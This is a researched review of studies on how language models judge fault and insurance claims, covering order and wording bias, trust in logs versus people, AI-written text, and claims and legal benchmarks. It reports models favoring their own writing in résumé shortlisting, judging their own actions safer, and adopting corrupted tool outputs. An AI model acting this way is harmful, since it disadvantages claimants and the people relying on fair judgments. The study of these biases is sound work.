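No one seems to have tested whether a model's verdict changes when a fault form lists the machine before the human, but evidence from related tasks suggests that it could. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reversed the order of two possible actions in moral dilemmas, which made relatively little difference to GPT-4o but more to LLaMA-4-Maverick. The paper also found that a model told to imagine itself as one of the parties tended to blame the other. A model that an insurer instructs to act for its own customer may show the same bias.

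Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to small changes in labels, such as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments did not hold up, because researchers had not separated the models' preferences from the effects of how the options were presented.

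Newer models still show this bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models on twenty moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. When the answers were yes or no, the two Gemini models favored whichever option came first, while the Claude models with a noticeable order preference favored the last. Changing the answer labels could reverse a model's preference. Always listing the driver second would therefore not be a reliable fix, since it might lead one model to blame the driver less and another to blame the driver more.

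### "Was the driver at fault?"

Models asked for a yes-or-no verdict often contradict themselves when the question is reversed. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with people. PsyPost reports that the models tended to answer "no" even when the researchers had rephrased the dilemma so that "no" meant the opposite. People's answers stayed fairly stable. The models showed the same bias on everyday conflicts from Reddit's AITA forum, which are closer to fault disputes than most moral dilemmas are.

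Training a model to be a chatbot may cause the bias toward answering "no". The researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found a strong "no" bias in the version fine-tuned for chat, but not in the one without fine-tuning.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models that are now old, also reports a lean toward "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no in English raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

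Applied to a crash, this bias could decide the verdict. Imagine that a model answers "yes" to "Was the driver at fault?" 30% of the time, and "no" to "Was the driver free of fault?" 90% of the time. Both answers blame the driver, so the wording alone has moved the rate of blame by 60 points. Huang separates the two ingredients with a little arithmetic. If p₊ is the rate of blame when "yes" means at fault, and p₋ is the rate when "no" does, then

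b = p₊ − p₋ = 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 = 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2.

Here b is the pull of the wording, negative because it favors "no", and z is the underlying verdict with that pull canceled out. Both run from −1 to 1, so this model leans slightly toward blaming the driver. (The crash numbers are invented. Huang's dilemmas asked whether to approve of an action, not who was at fault.)

The pull can come from the word "no" or from its position on the page, so Huang varied the two separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest overall pull, −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. The data for this configuration were incomplete.

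GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced their order, Luna still had a bias of 0.42 toward whichever answer affirmed the question. If that carried over to fault, Luna would tend to blame the driver when asked "Was the driver at fault?" and the driving system when asked "Was the driving system at fault?" Sonnet 4.5 would tend to clear whichever party the question named.

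The effect disappeared where a model strongly favored one answer and was strongest where it was almost evenly split, as it may well be on contested insurance claims. Ratings were steadier than yes-or-no answers. When Huang had the models rate each action from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, their ratings for logically equivalent versions of the question typically differed by only 0.10 to 0.21 on the same −1 to 1 scale.

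Cheung and colleagues found that models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting would help more people. A model with that preference might blame a driver who swerved into someone more than one who failed to brake. When a human supervisor fails to intervene, the same preference would reduce the supervisor's blame and so counteract the moral crumple zone. But a model that recommends inaction in advance may not excuse it afterward, especially in a driver whose whole job was to step in.

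### Asking for a verdict or just for a reply

Letting the model answer in its own words is one way to avoid these problems, but how well it works seems to depend on whether the prompt asks for a decision. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* had four models judge 100 unedited Reddit conflicts in several formats. When the models had to choose a verdict and then explain it, they put the narrator alone at fault in 38.2% of answers. When they received only the post, with no instructions, they did so in 9.2% of answers and gave no verdict in 21%. They mostly offered support and practical advice instead.

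The researchers chose the conflicts so that each kind of verdict was equally common in GPT-4.1's original answers, so the 38.2% is not a typical rate. Free-form replies were also hard to classify. Two human annotators agreed on the exact verdict only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame. Still, these problems don't easily explain such a large drop.

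Smaller changes to the prompt also affected verdicts. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of them, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. When the prompt stayed the same, the models were inconsistent on about 8% of conflicts.

Huang had much better results with free text. The prompt described two courses of action and asked the model to state its decision, which a separate model then recorded. The models committed to a decision in 97.5% of replies, and two recording models agreed 99.3% of the time. The decisions also closely matched the models' numerical ratings. Free text probably worked better here because Huang asked for a choice, while the Reddit prompt contained no request. A claims handler is therefore more likely to get a verdict by asking which party was at fault than by pasting in a driver's account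 and waiting for a reaction, which may produce sympathy instead.

Extended reasoning helps, but not reliably. It reduced Sonnet 4.5's overall pull toward "no" by 0.70, and Luna's preference for affirming the question fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest setting. But four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the Reddit conflicts. A model may also fail to reason when told to. At its low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99.1% of Huang's questions. It might reason more on a long claims file, but an insurer would have to check the usage records to know.

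## Whether language models favor AI

The wording and layout of a question can help or hurt any party, but a bias toward AI would specifically help AI systems or the people who use them to write. Researchers have found several tendencies in language models that look like such a bias, but most of their studies were not about blame.

Suppose that after the shared-control crash, the driver says the car gave no warning, but the car's log records one two seconds before impact. A fault-judging model might treat the log as correct because a machine produced it. It might rate the manufacturer's letter as more convincing than the driver's statement because a chatbot wrote the letter. Or it might find that the driving system failed but blame it less than a human who failed in the same way, which is the only one of the three cases where the model spares an AI from blame.

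These tendencies can help opposite sides. If the log shows that the warning came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to react, a model that relies on machine records will favor the driver. A preference for AI-written text will also help a driver who has a chatbot write the statement. Evidence that a model has one tendency is therefore weak evidence that it has another.

### Trust in experts and algorithms

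In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (January 2026), Bo, Mok and Anderson asked six models how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each family. The tasks included diagnosing a disease, driving a car and recommending music. The models rated their trust in the expert and the algorithm from 1 to 100 without knowing how good either was.

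On average, the models rated the algorithm and the expert similarly. Only GPT-5 showed a statistically significant gap, in favor of the algorithm. But all six models gave the algorithm the higher rating more often than chance would predict. Both results can be true if the algorithm's rating was usually slightly higher and the expert's was sometimes much higher. However, the models tended to prefer experts for subjective tasks.

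The researchers also showed the models ten past predictions by an expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes, then asked them to bet $100 on which would get the next prediction right. Either the expert was 90% accurate and the algorithm 50%, or the other way around. The six models mostly bet on the better predictor. They did so slightly more often when it was the algorithm, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

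An earlier round of the same experiments, in mid-2024, had produced very different results. When asked directly, all eight models rated human experts above algorithms, by an average of 5 to 31 points. Yet when they saw the track records, most chose the algorithm too often, even when it was clearly worse. When predicting whether offenders would reoffend, they bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time, although it was the better predictor in only half of the trials. When both predictors were called algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the labels seem to have caused the difference.

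The size of the change is easier to see as the chance of a correct bet, which can be calculated from the regressions that Bo and colleagues published. The chance is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−x),

where x is a sum of coefficients. For a smaller model in 2024, x was −0.78 when the human was the better predictor, and −0.78 + 2.04 = 1.26 when the algorithm was.

| Models | Correct bets when the human was better | Correct bets when the algorithm was better |
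|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

These are estimates for a typical task. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the smaller models of 2024 did worse than chance when the human was better. By 2026, the bias had nearly disappeared from the bets, while the stated ratings had moved from favoring experts to slightly favoring algorithms.

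An "algorithm" also differs from an AI system like the model itself. When the researchers replaced "algorithm" with "LLM agent" in the 2024 ratings, the models expressed less trust, so at least at that time they showed no favoritism toward systems like themselves.

### A driver's account against the car's log

A claims file rarely shows how reliable the driver or the crash log has been in the past, so the model has to decide which to believe from the content and appearance of the two accounts. There seems to be no published test of this with crash logs, but Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) tested something similar in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*. They gave four open models a sensor record and a user's claim that contradicted it, and had each model choose among four answers. The sensor record was always correct. In one case, a smartwatch's motion readings showed that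 the user was walking, but the user claimed to be sitting at a desk.

| Form of the sensor record | Followed the sensor | Followed the user |
|---|---|---|
| Raw motion readings | 0–2% | 90–100% |
| Event log from a smart home | 8–38% | 63–92% |
| Labeled health readings, such as heart rate with the user's normal level | 5–55% | 0–15% |

The ranges cover the four models, and the remaining answers matched neither source. When the sensor gave raw numbers, the models' answers almost always matched the person's account. When its readings were clearly labeled, two models' answers usually matched the sensor, while the other two models mostly chose an answer that neither source supported.

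Zhang and colleagues describe this as giving the user too much authority, but the models may have been unable to read the numbers. Two of them chose the right answer only 29% to 41% of the time when given the sensor records without a user's claim, and guessing would get 25%. They also had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. A large current model that could work through a log step by step might do much better.

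Models can favor numbers over text when the numbers are easy to read. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven small open models a series of 16 risk scores between 0 and 1, along with a written summary that pointed to the opposite conclusion. Neither source was more reliable overall. The Qwen3 models favored the numbers, while Llama and Mistral leaned more toward the text. Both studies tested a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. It followed the user every time when the sensor record was a list of raw motion readings, but favored the numbers when they were simple risk scores. The text also differed, since one study used a person's claim about their own behavior and the other used a summary of data. Still, the same model could plausibly favor the driver's account if an insurer pasted in a raw log, and the car's data if the insurer pasted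 in a tidy one.

Carletti and colleagues also found that the models generally gave more weight to whatever evidence came last. The models were good at following the source with the more recent timestamps, but worse at discounting a source that was marked as corrupted or had half its values missing. A note in the file that the log has gaps might therefore have less effect than it should.

The models made their largest errors when given a forecast that contradicted the data. The researchers told them it came from a forecasting tool that had analyzed the same data. When the data came first and the forecast second, the Qwen3 and Gemma models followed the forecast almost every time in many tests. Llama and Mistral were much less affected. Vehicle data may reach an insurer with a similar conclusion attached, such as an analysis program's statement that the driver was inattentive, and a model could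 adopt that conclusion without weighing the log against the driver's account.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work in which AI agents adopted corrupted outputs more than a third of the time for every tool tested. It also cites a study in which models often ignored a wrong reference answer, so models commonly, but not always, defer to the information they are given.

Who the human is can matter as much as whether the other source is a machine. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that a person and another language model had given opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The models changed their original answer on only 4% to 13% of questions. When the person was an expert, 81% to 95% of those changes were toward the person's answer, depending on the type of question. When the person was a friend, only 28% to 40% were, and the rest were toward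 the other model's answer. The researchers gave friends and experts the right answer equally often, so the difference was not due to accuracy.

A driver is probably more like the friend, while an engineer hired by the manufacturer is an expert. A model with this tendency would help the party that can afford an expert, even if no machine were involved. Telling the model to ignore the label may not remove the tendency. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that several of twelve models strongly preferred some named sources, such as publishers and platforms, over others, even when the prompt told them not to.

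Believing the log is often reasonable, because a driver may misremember a frightening few seconds and has money at stake, while a log records times precisely. But both can be right. The log may show that the system issued a warning, while the driver truthfully reports that no sound came from the speaker. A careful model would check what the log measured. Judging the driver's honesty is harder. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that a reader often can't tell from documents alone whether a witness is credible.

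### High estimates for AI jobs and degrees

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports a more general bias toward AI. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When asked for the five best options in investment, study, careers or startups, the models included AI in about 75% of their lists and usually put it first.

AI might deserve its place on those lists, so the researchers also compared the models' salary estimates with official records. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. The researchers then changed only the job title, keeping the occupation, place, industry and year the same. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, while the recorded difference between the matched jobs was under 3%.

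The salary records come from US employers' filings for foreign workers and give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for an occupation and area, rather than what the employer pays. If companies pay AI specialists well above that rate, some of the models' apparent overestimate could reflect real salaries.

The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programs awarded, by about 28% more than for similar computing programs. The gap was about 15% for programs that had records from the previous year, so part of it may come from guesses about new programs. But all 11 models erred in the same direction on both salaries and degrees, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training.

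Trabelsi and colleagues did not ask about harm, fault or responsibility, so their results provide very little evidence about blame. A language model can predict high salaries for AI engineers and still judge that a driving system should have braked. A bias in favor of AI could even make its judgment of the system harsher. In the Path Model, people blame an agent for an accident partly because the agent could have prevented it, so a language model that overestimates what AI can do may also overestimate what the driving system could have done.

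### The preference for AI-written text

The evidence that language models prefer text written by language models is stronger. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each model wrote descriptions and judged those written by all five, and the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

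In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed their results. Averaged over all combinations of writer and judge, the models chose the AI-written text about 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the judge, while people chose them 36% of the time.

Żatuchin wanted to know whether each model had a further preference for its own writing. Let y be the share of choices in which judge j picked writer i's text over the human text. Then

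y = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ (if i and j are the same model) + error.

Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how much all the judges liked writer i's text, and bⱼ is how much judge j liked AI-written text in general. When a model judges its own text, γ is the premium it gives that text beyond what these three terms explain.

Across the three kinds of items combined, the premium γ was 1.9 percentage points. To test whether this could be chance, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as "the same model" for each writer, in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these gave a premium at least as large, so the result is not statistically significant. The test would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. Even a premium of 4 points would be small next to the 41-to-59-point gap between models and people for GPT-4's product descriptions.

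All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question matters to its business, though anyone can recompute the numbers from public data. Other work Żatuchin cites finds the same tendency on average, but results vary by model. In one study of 20 models that compared answers of equal quality, eight favored their own answers and nine favored the other answers. Some studies found that models favor text from related models by roughly 3 to 12 points.

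Familiarity could explain why language models prefer each other's writing. Żatuchin cites research in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever had written it. Models trained on similar data probably produce text that is predictable to one another. If so, a model could prefer AI-written text without recognizing it as AI-written, let alone favoring AI in general.

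#### Résumés

Résumés resemble a claimant's statement more than film summaries do, because résumé writers describe themselves and are affected by the reader's choice. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before chatbots became common. They had models write a new summary for each résumé based on the rest of its text. Each model then chose between the human summary and its own, without seeing who had written them.

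The researchers report that the larger models had a bias of 67% to 82%, after adjusting for features of the writing such as length, tone and complexity. Each figure is the difference between two probabilities, so GPT-4o's bias of 82% means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and an otherwise comparable human one about 9%.

The models' summaries might have been better in ways the adjustment missed, so the researchers also asked people to compare some of the pairs. All three models in this comparison consistently chose their own summaries, even when people thought the human version was better. Only 18 people took part, each judging 30 pairs, but the result makes it less likely that the models were just rewarding good writing.

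Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but comparing a model's own text with human text can't show whether the model prefers its own writing or AI writing in general. When the models compared their own summaries with another model's, the results were mixed. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. This fits Żatuchin's finding of a shared preference fairly well, although DeepSeek-V3 showed some preference for its own text.

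To estimate the practical effect, the researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. A model chose four finalists from ten résumés, two versions for each of five candidates. Depending on the occupation, the version with the model's own summary was 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. Most models also preferred their own text when they had only polished a human summary, although the preference was often weaker.

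#### When the reader knows who wrote it

Models can favor AI-written text and still rate it lower when it is labeled as AI-written. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one story in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage, and 556 people and 13 models chose which version matched the style better. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

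| Labels | People who chose the AI text | Models that chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so the AI text appeared to be human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

In this setting, the models were more biased against AI than people were. The labels moved the models' choices by 34 percentage points and people's by 14. The effect persisted when the writer was described as "an award-winning AI" and when the researchers used text from 14 models.

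Without labels, the models did not prefer the AI text. Perhaps GPT-4's prose stands out less beside a celebrated author's than beside an ordinary product description. If so, the advantage of using a chatbot should be greatest for people who don't write well, and most people who file insurance claims are not professional writers.

### A claimant without a chatbot

The injured pedestrian might type a few hurried paragraphs on a phone, while the manufacturer's claims department has a language model draft its reply. The insurer would then give both to a model that judges fault. If that model favors AI-written text, as other models have with résumés and product descriptions, the pedestrian starts at a disadvantage unrelated to the crash.

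No study here measured how many points of fault that disadvantage would add. In the experiments, models chose the better text or product, and the two texts described the same thing. In a dispute, the parties describe different facts, and the model has to assign fault. Writing style should have little effect when there is strong evidence, such as a video of the crash. It is more likely to matter when the accounts conflict and nothing else in the file resolves the conflict.

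Some of the advantage would also be legitimate. A chatbot can put events in order, include the time and place, and leave out complaints about the other party's manners, which makes the statement easier for any reader to use. But it can also change the evidence by turning "I think I looked" into "I looked". A pedestrian who signs the stronger sentence may seem more believable until a video contradicts it.

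If models share a preference for AI-written text, the pedestrian doesn't need to guess which model the insurer uses, because almost any good chatbot would help. The insurer also can't count on removing the advantage by using a different model as the judge. Disclosure might unfairly hurt the pedestrian. The results of Haverals and Martin suggest that if the pedestrian admits to using a chatbot and the company doesn't, the pedestrian could get less credit for writing of the same quality. Their study was about literary style, though, and labeling a statement of facts as AI-written could have a smaller effect.

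This bias favors people and companies that use AI, not AI systems accused of causing harm. The bias would help the company just as much if a human employee had been driving a car with no automation.

### Whether any of this spares AI from blame

Language models probably don't favor AI when they judge fault. Their trust in algorithms concerns who is right, and their preference for AI-written text concerns which account reads better. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question. It finds that models often judge an action as safer or more correct when it appears to be their own than when the same action appears to be someone else's. But a model judging fault has no obvious reason to treat a driving system's failure to brake as its own action.

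The few results that directly concern an AI's responsibility don't show general leniency toward AI. Chu and colleagues ran crash experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 usually judged machine drivers more harshly than human ones. In the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, wrong advice excused a patient about equally whether it came from a person or an AI agent.

Both models tended to hold a driverless car less responsible than a human driver when Chu and colleagues did not include the car's manufacturer in the question. This is the best evidence that language models are lenient toward AI, but one reason the models gave would shift blame to the companies behind the car rather than remove it.

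Comparing how much a language model blames an AI and its user also can't show whether the model favors AI, because the AI and the user usually do different things. In an experiment with 50 people, Carro and Lagnado found that participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and its user 45. But in their role-swap experiments, people blamed a human more than an AI in the same role. A language model could show the same combination, and a researcher who ran only the first kind of experiment would conclude that it was biased against AI.

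An insurer that uses a language model today has good reason to worry that the model will favor the better-written statement, and some reason to worry that it will accept a machine's conclusion without checking it. The insurer has much less reason to worry that the model will protect AI systems because it is one itself. That could change with newer models, whose stated trust in algorithms has shifted in AI's favor since 2024.

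## Tests on insurance claims, legal disputes and moderation

Most experiments on blame use stories of a paragraph or two that state plainly what each party did. In a real claims file, the parties contradict each other, and the answer may depend on the wording of a policy. Researchers have begun testing language models on more realistic tasks, but none of their tests on insurance, legal disputes or moderation requires a model to divide fault between a person and an automated system. The tests do show how reliably models handle other parts of the work, and which other features of a party can change the result.

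### From single rules to a payout

The largest of the insurance tests, *InsClaimBench* (2026), contains 3,780 auto, property and health claims. Deciding a claim means answering many small questions, such as whether the customer left something out when applying and whether the insurer already knew about it. Claims experts and language models wrote these questions, called atomic rules, based on policies, laws and the experts' knowledge. The answers feed into three larger judgments: whether the contract and claimant are eligible, what happened and what caused it, and whether the policy covers it. The experts' formulas then turn the answers into a payout decision and amount.

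GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the claim files so that every rule had a known answer, and the formulas gave the correct payouts. Four claims experts judged about a tenth of the case families without seeing these answers and agreed with 96.8% of the payout decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the six models tested, but no model's accuracy changed by more than about one percentage point when a DeepSeek model wrote the files instead.

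| Model | Single rules right | Every rule in the file right | Payout decision right | Decision and amount right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 36.9% | 80.1% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.6% | 32.0% | 79.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 91.9% | 26.4% | 76.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5% | 15.0% | 74.2% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3% | 14.7% | 80.2% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.1% | 26.5% | 77.5% | 69.2% |

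The drop from the first column to the second is mostly arithmetic. A file has about 23 rules on average. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 95.5% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it would get all 23 right about

0.955²³ ≈ 0.35

of the time, which is close to the 36.9% it achieved.

The models answered the rules, the three larger judgments and the payout question in separate requests, without seeing their earlier answers. They never had to build the payout decisions from the rules, so arithmetic doesn't explain those decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol made the wrong payout decision in about 14% of the files where it got every rule right, and the right decision in about 76% of the files where it got at least one rule wrong. A correct payout decision is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the claim. An insurer that fed the earlier answers into the later questions might get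 different results.

All six models did worst at judging what happened and what caused it, which is the judgment most relevant to fault. They were right in 70% to 76% of files, compared with 97.6% for the human experts. GPT-5.6 Sol made the wrong payout decision in 42% of the files where it made a mistake about causation, compared with 63% of those where it made a mistake about eligibility. Mistakes about causation would probably matter more when dividing fault than when deciding a payout, since each party's percentage depends on what it did to cause the harm.

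The benchmark also has 3,405 pairs of files in which one version changes the facts behind a rule. In pairs where this change should have reversed one of the three larger judgments, models that had judged the first version correctly got the second one wrong 29% to 40% of the time. This is a problem for using matched pairs to look for bias, because a model that gives a human driver and a driving system the same share of fault may be fair or may have overlooked the change of driver.

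The claims are synthetic, so their evidence has fewer gaps and contradictions than that in real files. They also concern what an insurer owes under a policy, not how two parties should share the fault.

### The same damage, a different claimant

A model can also treat customers differently when their claims are the same. In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues gave six models 1,388 vehicle claims, each with a photo of the accident, the vehicle's value and its coverage limits. The models rated the damage, decided whether the claim was eligible and set an amount. The researchers varied the claimant's gender (male, female, non-binary or not specified), whether the file included a name, and whether it included a short description of the accident. This gave 16 versions of each claim and 133,248 evaluations in total.

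No version of a claim had a correct amount. The researchers looked for differences between versions of the same claim, as in a matched-pair test of blame. But they did not ask who was at fault, and none of the claimants was an automated system.

When the file included both a name and a description, no model treated men and women significantly differently. An audit that compared only men and women, using only that prompt, would have passed all six models. Across all versions of the prompt, nine differences were significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and eight of them involved non-binary or unspecified claimants. GPT-4o had seven of the nine, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one each, and Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had none.

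The group GPT-4o favored depended on the prompt. With a name in the file, it gave claimants of unspecified gender $142 to $288 more than other groups in the statistically significant comparisons. With the description but no name, that advantage disappeared, and non-binary claimants got $236 more than men. With neither, there were no significant differences.

The names may explain part of this. Huang and colleagues used only one name per group (James, Mary, Alex and Taylor). Claimants of unspecified gender were always called Taylor, so GPT-4o may have been responding to the name and not to the missing gender. That would explain why their advantage disappeared when the name was removed. Testing several names per group would show which explanation is right. Either way, GPT-4o valued identical damage differently, and removing the name created a gap in favor of a different group.

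### Fault shares from dashcam video

Tamura and Shin (2026), in *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested something closer to apportionment. They asked models to divide responsibility for a crash between the car with the camera and another party, in percentages that sum to 100. The models received ten frames of video and written notes about the scene, the causes of the crash and how to prevent it. The other party was usually a vehicle or motorcyclist, and none was automated.

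The study's weakness is that a language model wrote its answer key. That model was given eight frames and the same kind of notes, then assigned the percentages, so an answer counts as correct when it matches another model's.

GPT-5, with no special training, matched the answer key exactly in 38.5% of cases and came within ten points in 79.1%. It named the same main culprit in 89.0%. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on the first model's answers to other crashes. It matched exactly in 79.1% of cases and named the same main culprit in 96.7%. (All these percentages fit a test set of only 91 videos.)

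The small model may have outscored GPT-5 because it learned the habits of the model that wrote the answers, including which percentages that model tends to choose, and not because it judges crashes better. If the answers were too harsh on motorcyclists, the small model could raise its score by learning to be harsh on them too, while GPT-5 would lose points for being fair.

Removing the images roughly doubled GPT-5's average error, from 12.1 to 24.9 points. Tamura and Shin conclude that the video contains information about responsibility that text can't replace. But the text-only version included only the description of the scene, not the notes on what had caused the crash, and some of the extra error may come from leaving those out.

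The researchers say nobody should use the system to decide real claims. It has no data on speed or braking and doesn't account for local law. A car under shared control would add another difficulty, because a dashcam can show that the car failed to brake but not whether the driver or the driving system was supposed to brake.

### Disputes with a real winner

A tribunal's past decisions are a better standard for checking answers than a model's opinion. In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) collected 104 auto-insurance disputes that had reached India's national consumer commission. In one, a truck owner bought insurance on December 19 and reported the truck stolen on December 23. The insurer claimed that the theft had happened on December 18, before the policy existed, and that the owner had shown its inspector a different truck. The commission sided with the owner because the police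 had investigated and a court had accepted their report.

Three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, chose the stronger side in each dispute based on a summary that left out the decisions. The customer had won 66% of the disputes, so a model that always chose the customer would have been right 66% of the time.

| How the researchers asked | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Majority vote of the three |
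|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the stronger party | 44% | 71% | 69% | 67% |
| Also rule on each side's demands | 45% | 69% | 78% | 70% |
| Rate every argument first, then do both | 77% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

Rating the arguments first helped Mistral a lot and made little difference to Llama. GPT-4o-mini did best without that step, but with only 104 disputes, a gap of eight points could easily be chance. The models were worse at predicting which individual demands the commission had accepted. The best result was 63%, while always giving the more common answer would score 60%.

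These results probably make the task look easier than it is. The researchers removed disputes without a clear winner. They also had the same three models summarize the commission's written decisions and identify the winners by majority vote. Whoever decided each case had therefore already filtered the facts in the summaries, and if the models misidentified a winner, the answer key would be wrong.

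The models' reasoning could also be odd. In the truck dispute, GPT-4o-mini correctly sided with the owner. The list of the insurer's arguments included an admission that its own inspector had been negligent. GPT-4o-mini rated this as a strong argument because the admission damaged the insurer's case.

Pawar and colleagues found a clearer bias in a second set of disputes, between trademark owners who complained about a website's name and the people who had registered it. The complainant had won two-thirds of the 351 cases, but Mistral chose the complainant in all but two. Even the best setup, which used Llama, identified only 31% of the cases that the registrant had won. A model that judged fault with this tendency would favor whoever filed the claim, whether against a person or the maker of a driving system.

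### Precedent and sympathy

Courts are supposed to ignore whether a party is likable, unless the law makes it relevant. In an earlier experiment, 31 US federal judges decided an appeal by a military officer convicted of aiding war crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and half received one that supported reversing it. Each judge read about a defendant who either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation or publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions.

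In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the case 100 times. It received the facts, both sides' briefs and the statute in full. The precedent and the trial judgment were too long to include, so it received summaries it had written of them. GPT-4o was significantly more likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent supported it, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while about 40% of the judges did. Telling GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges did not make it favor the sympathetic defendant.

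That result comes from a 2024 model. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment on several newer models, the results varied. Gemini 3 Pro also followed precedent, and sympathy had no effect on its decisions. Llama 4 Scout favored the sympathetic defendant, as did GPT-4.1 at one of two temperature settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on the sympathetic defendant at one setting and showed no effect at the other.

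The researchers suggest that these models detected subtle cues because they received the full documents, whereas the summaries given to GPT-4o left the cues out. This explanation is puzzling because, by the researchers' own account, the details about the defendant's character were in the facts and briefs, which GPT-4o also received in full.

A second experiment, in Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), concerned which state's law applied to a car accident. A passenger was severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court had already valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The case was in either Wyoming, where courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened, or South Dakota, where they apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Posner and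 Saran took that state to be the one where both people lived. Details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer made either the passenger or the driver more sympathetic.

GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score. Sympathy did not significantly influence either GPT-5 or the judges. The judges seemed reluctant to apply the cap, applying it in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran point out that South Dakota's standard leaves room for judgment, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate.

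These experiments show that a recent model can ignore a party's character when the law gives a fairly definite answer. Dividing fault is a harder test because no rule determines whether an inattentive driver should bear 50% or 60% of it, so an irrelevant feature can more easily influence the answer. In both experiments, the model also had to decide a point of law rather than who had caused the harm, and every party was human.

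### Telling the target from the aggressor

A moderation model that looks at one social media message at a time may punish a person under attack for answering abuse with an insult. There seems to be no published test of how often current language models make this mistake, but there is evidence that attackers are difficult to distinguish from people responding to abuse, and that models can misread hostile words.

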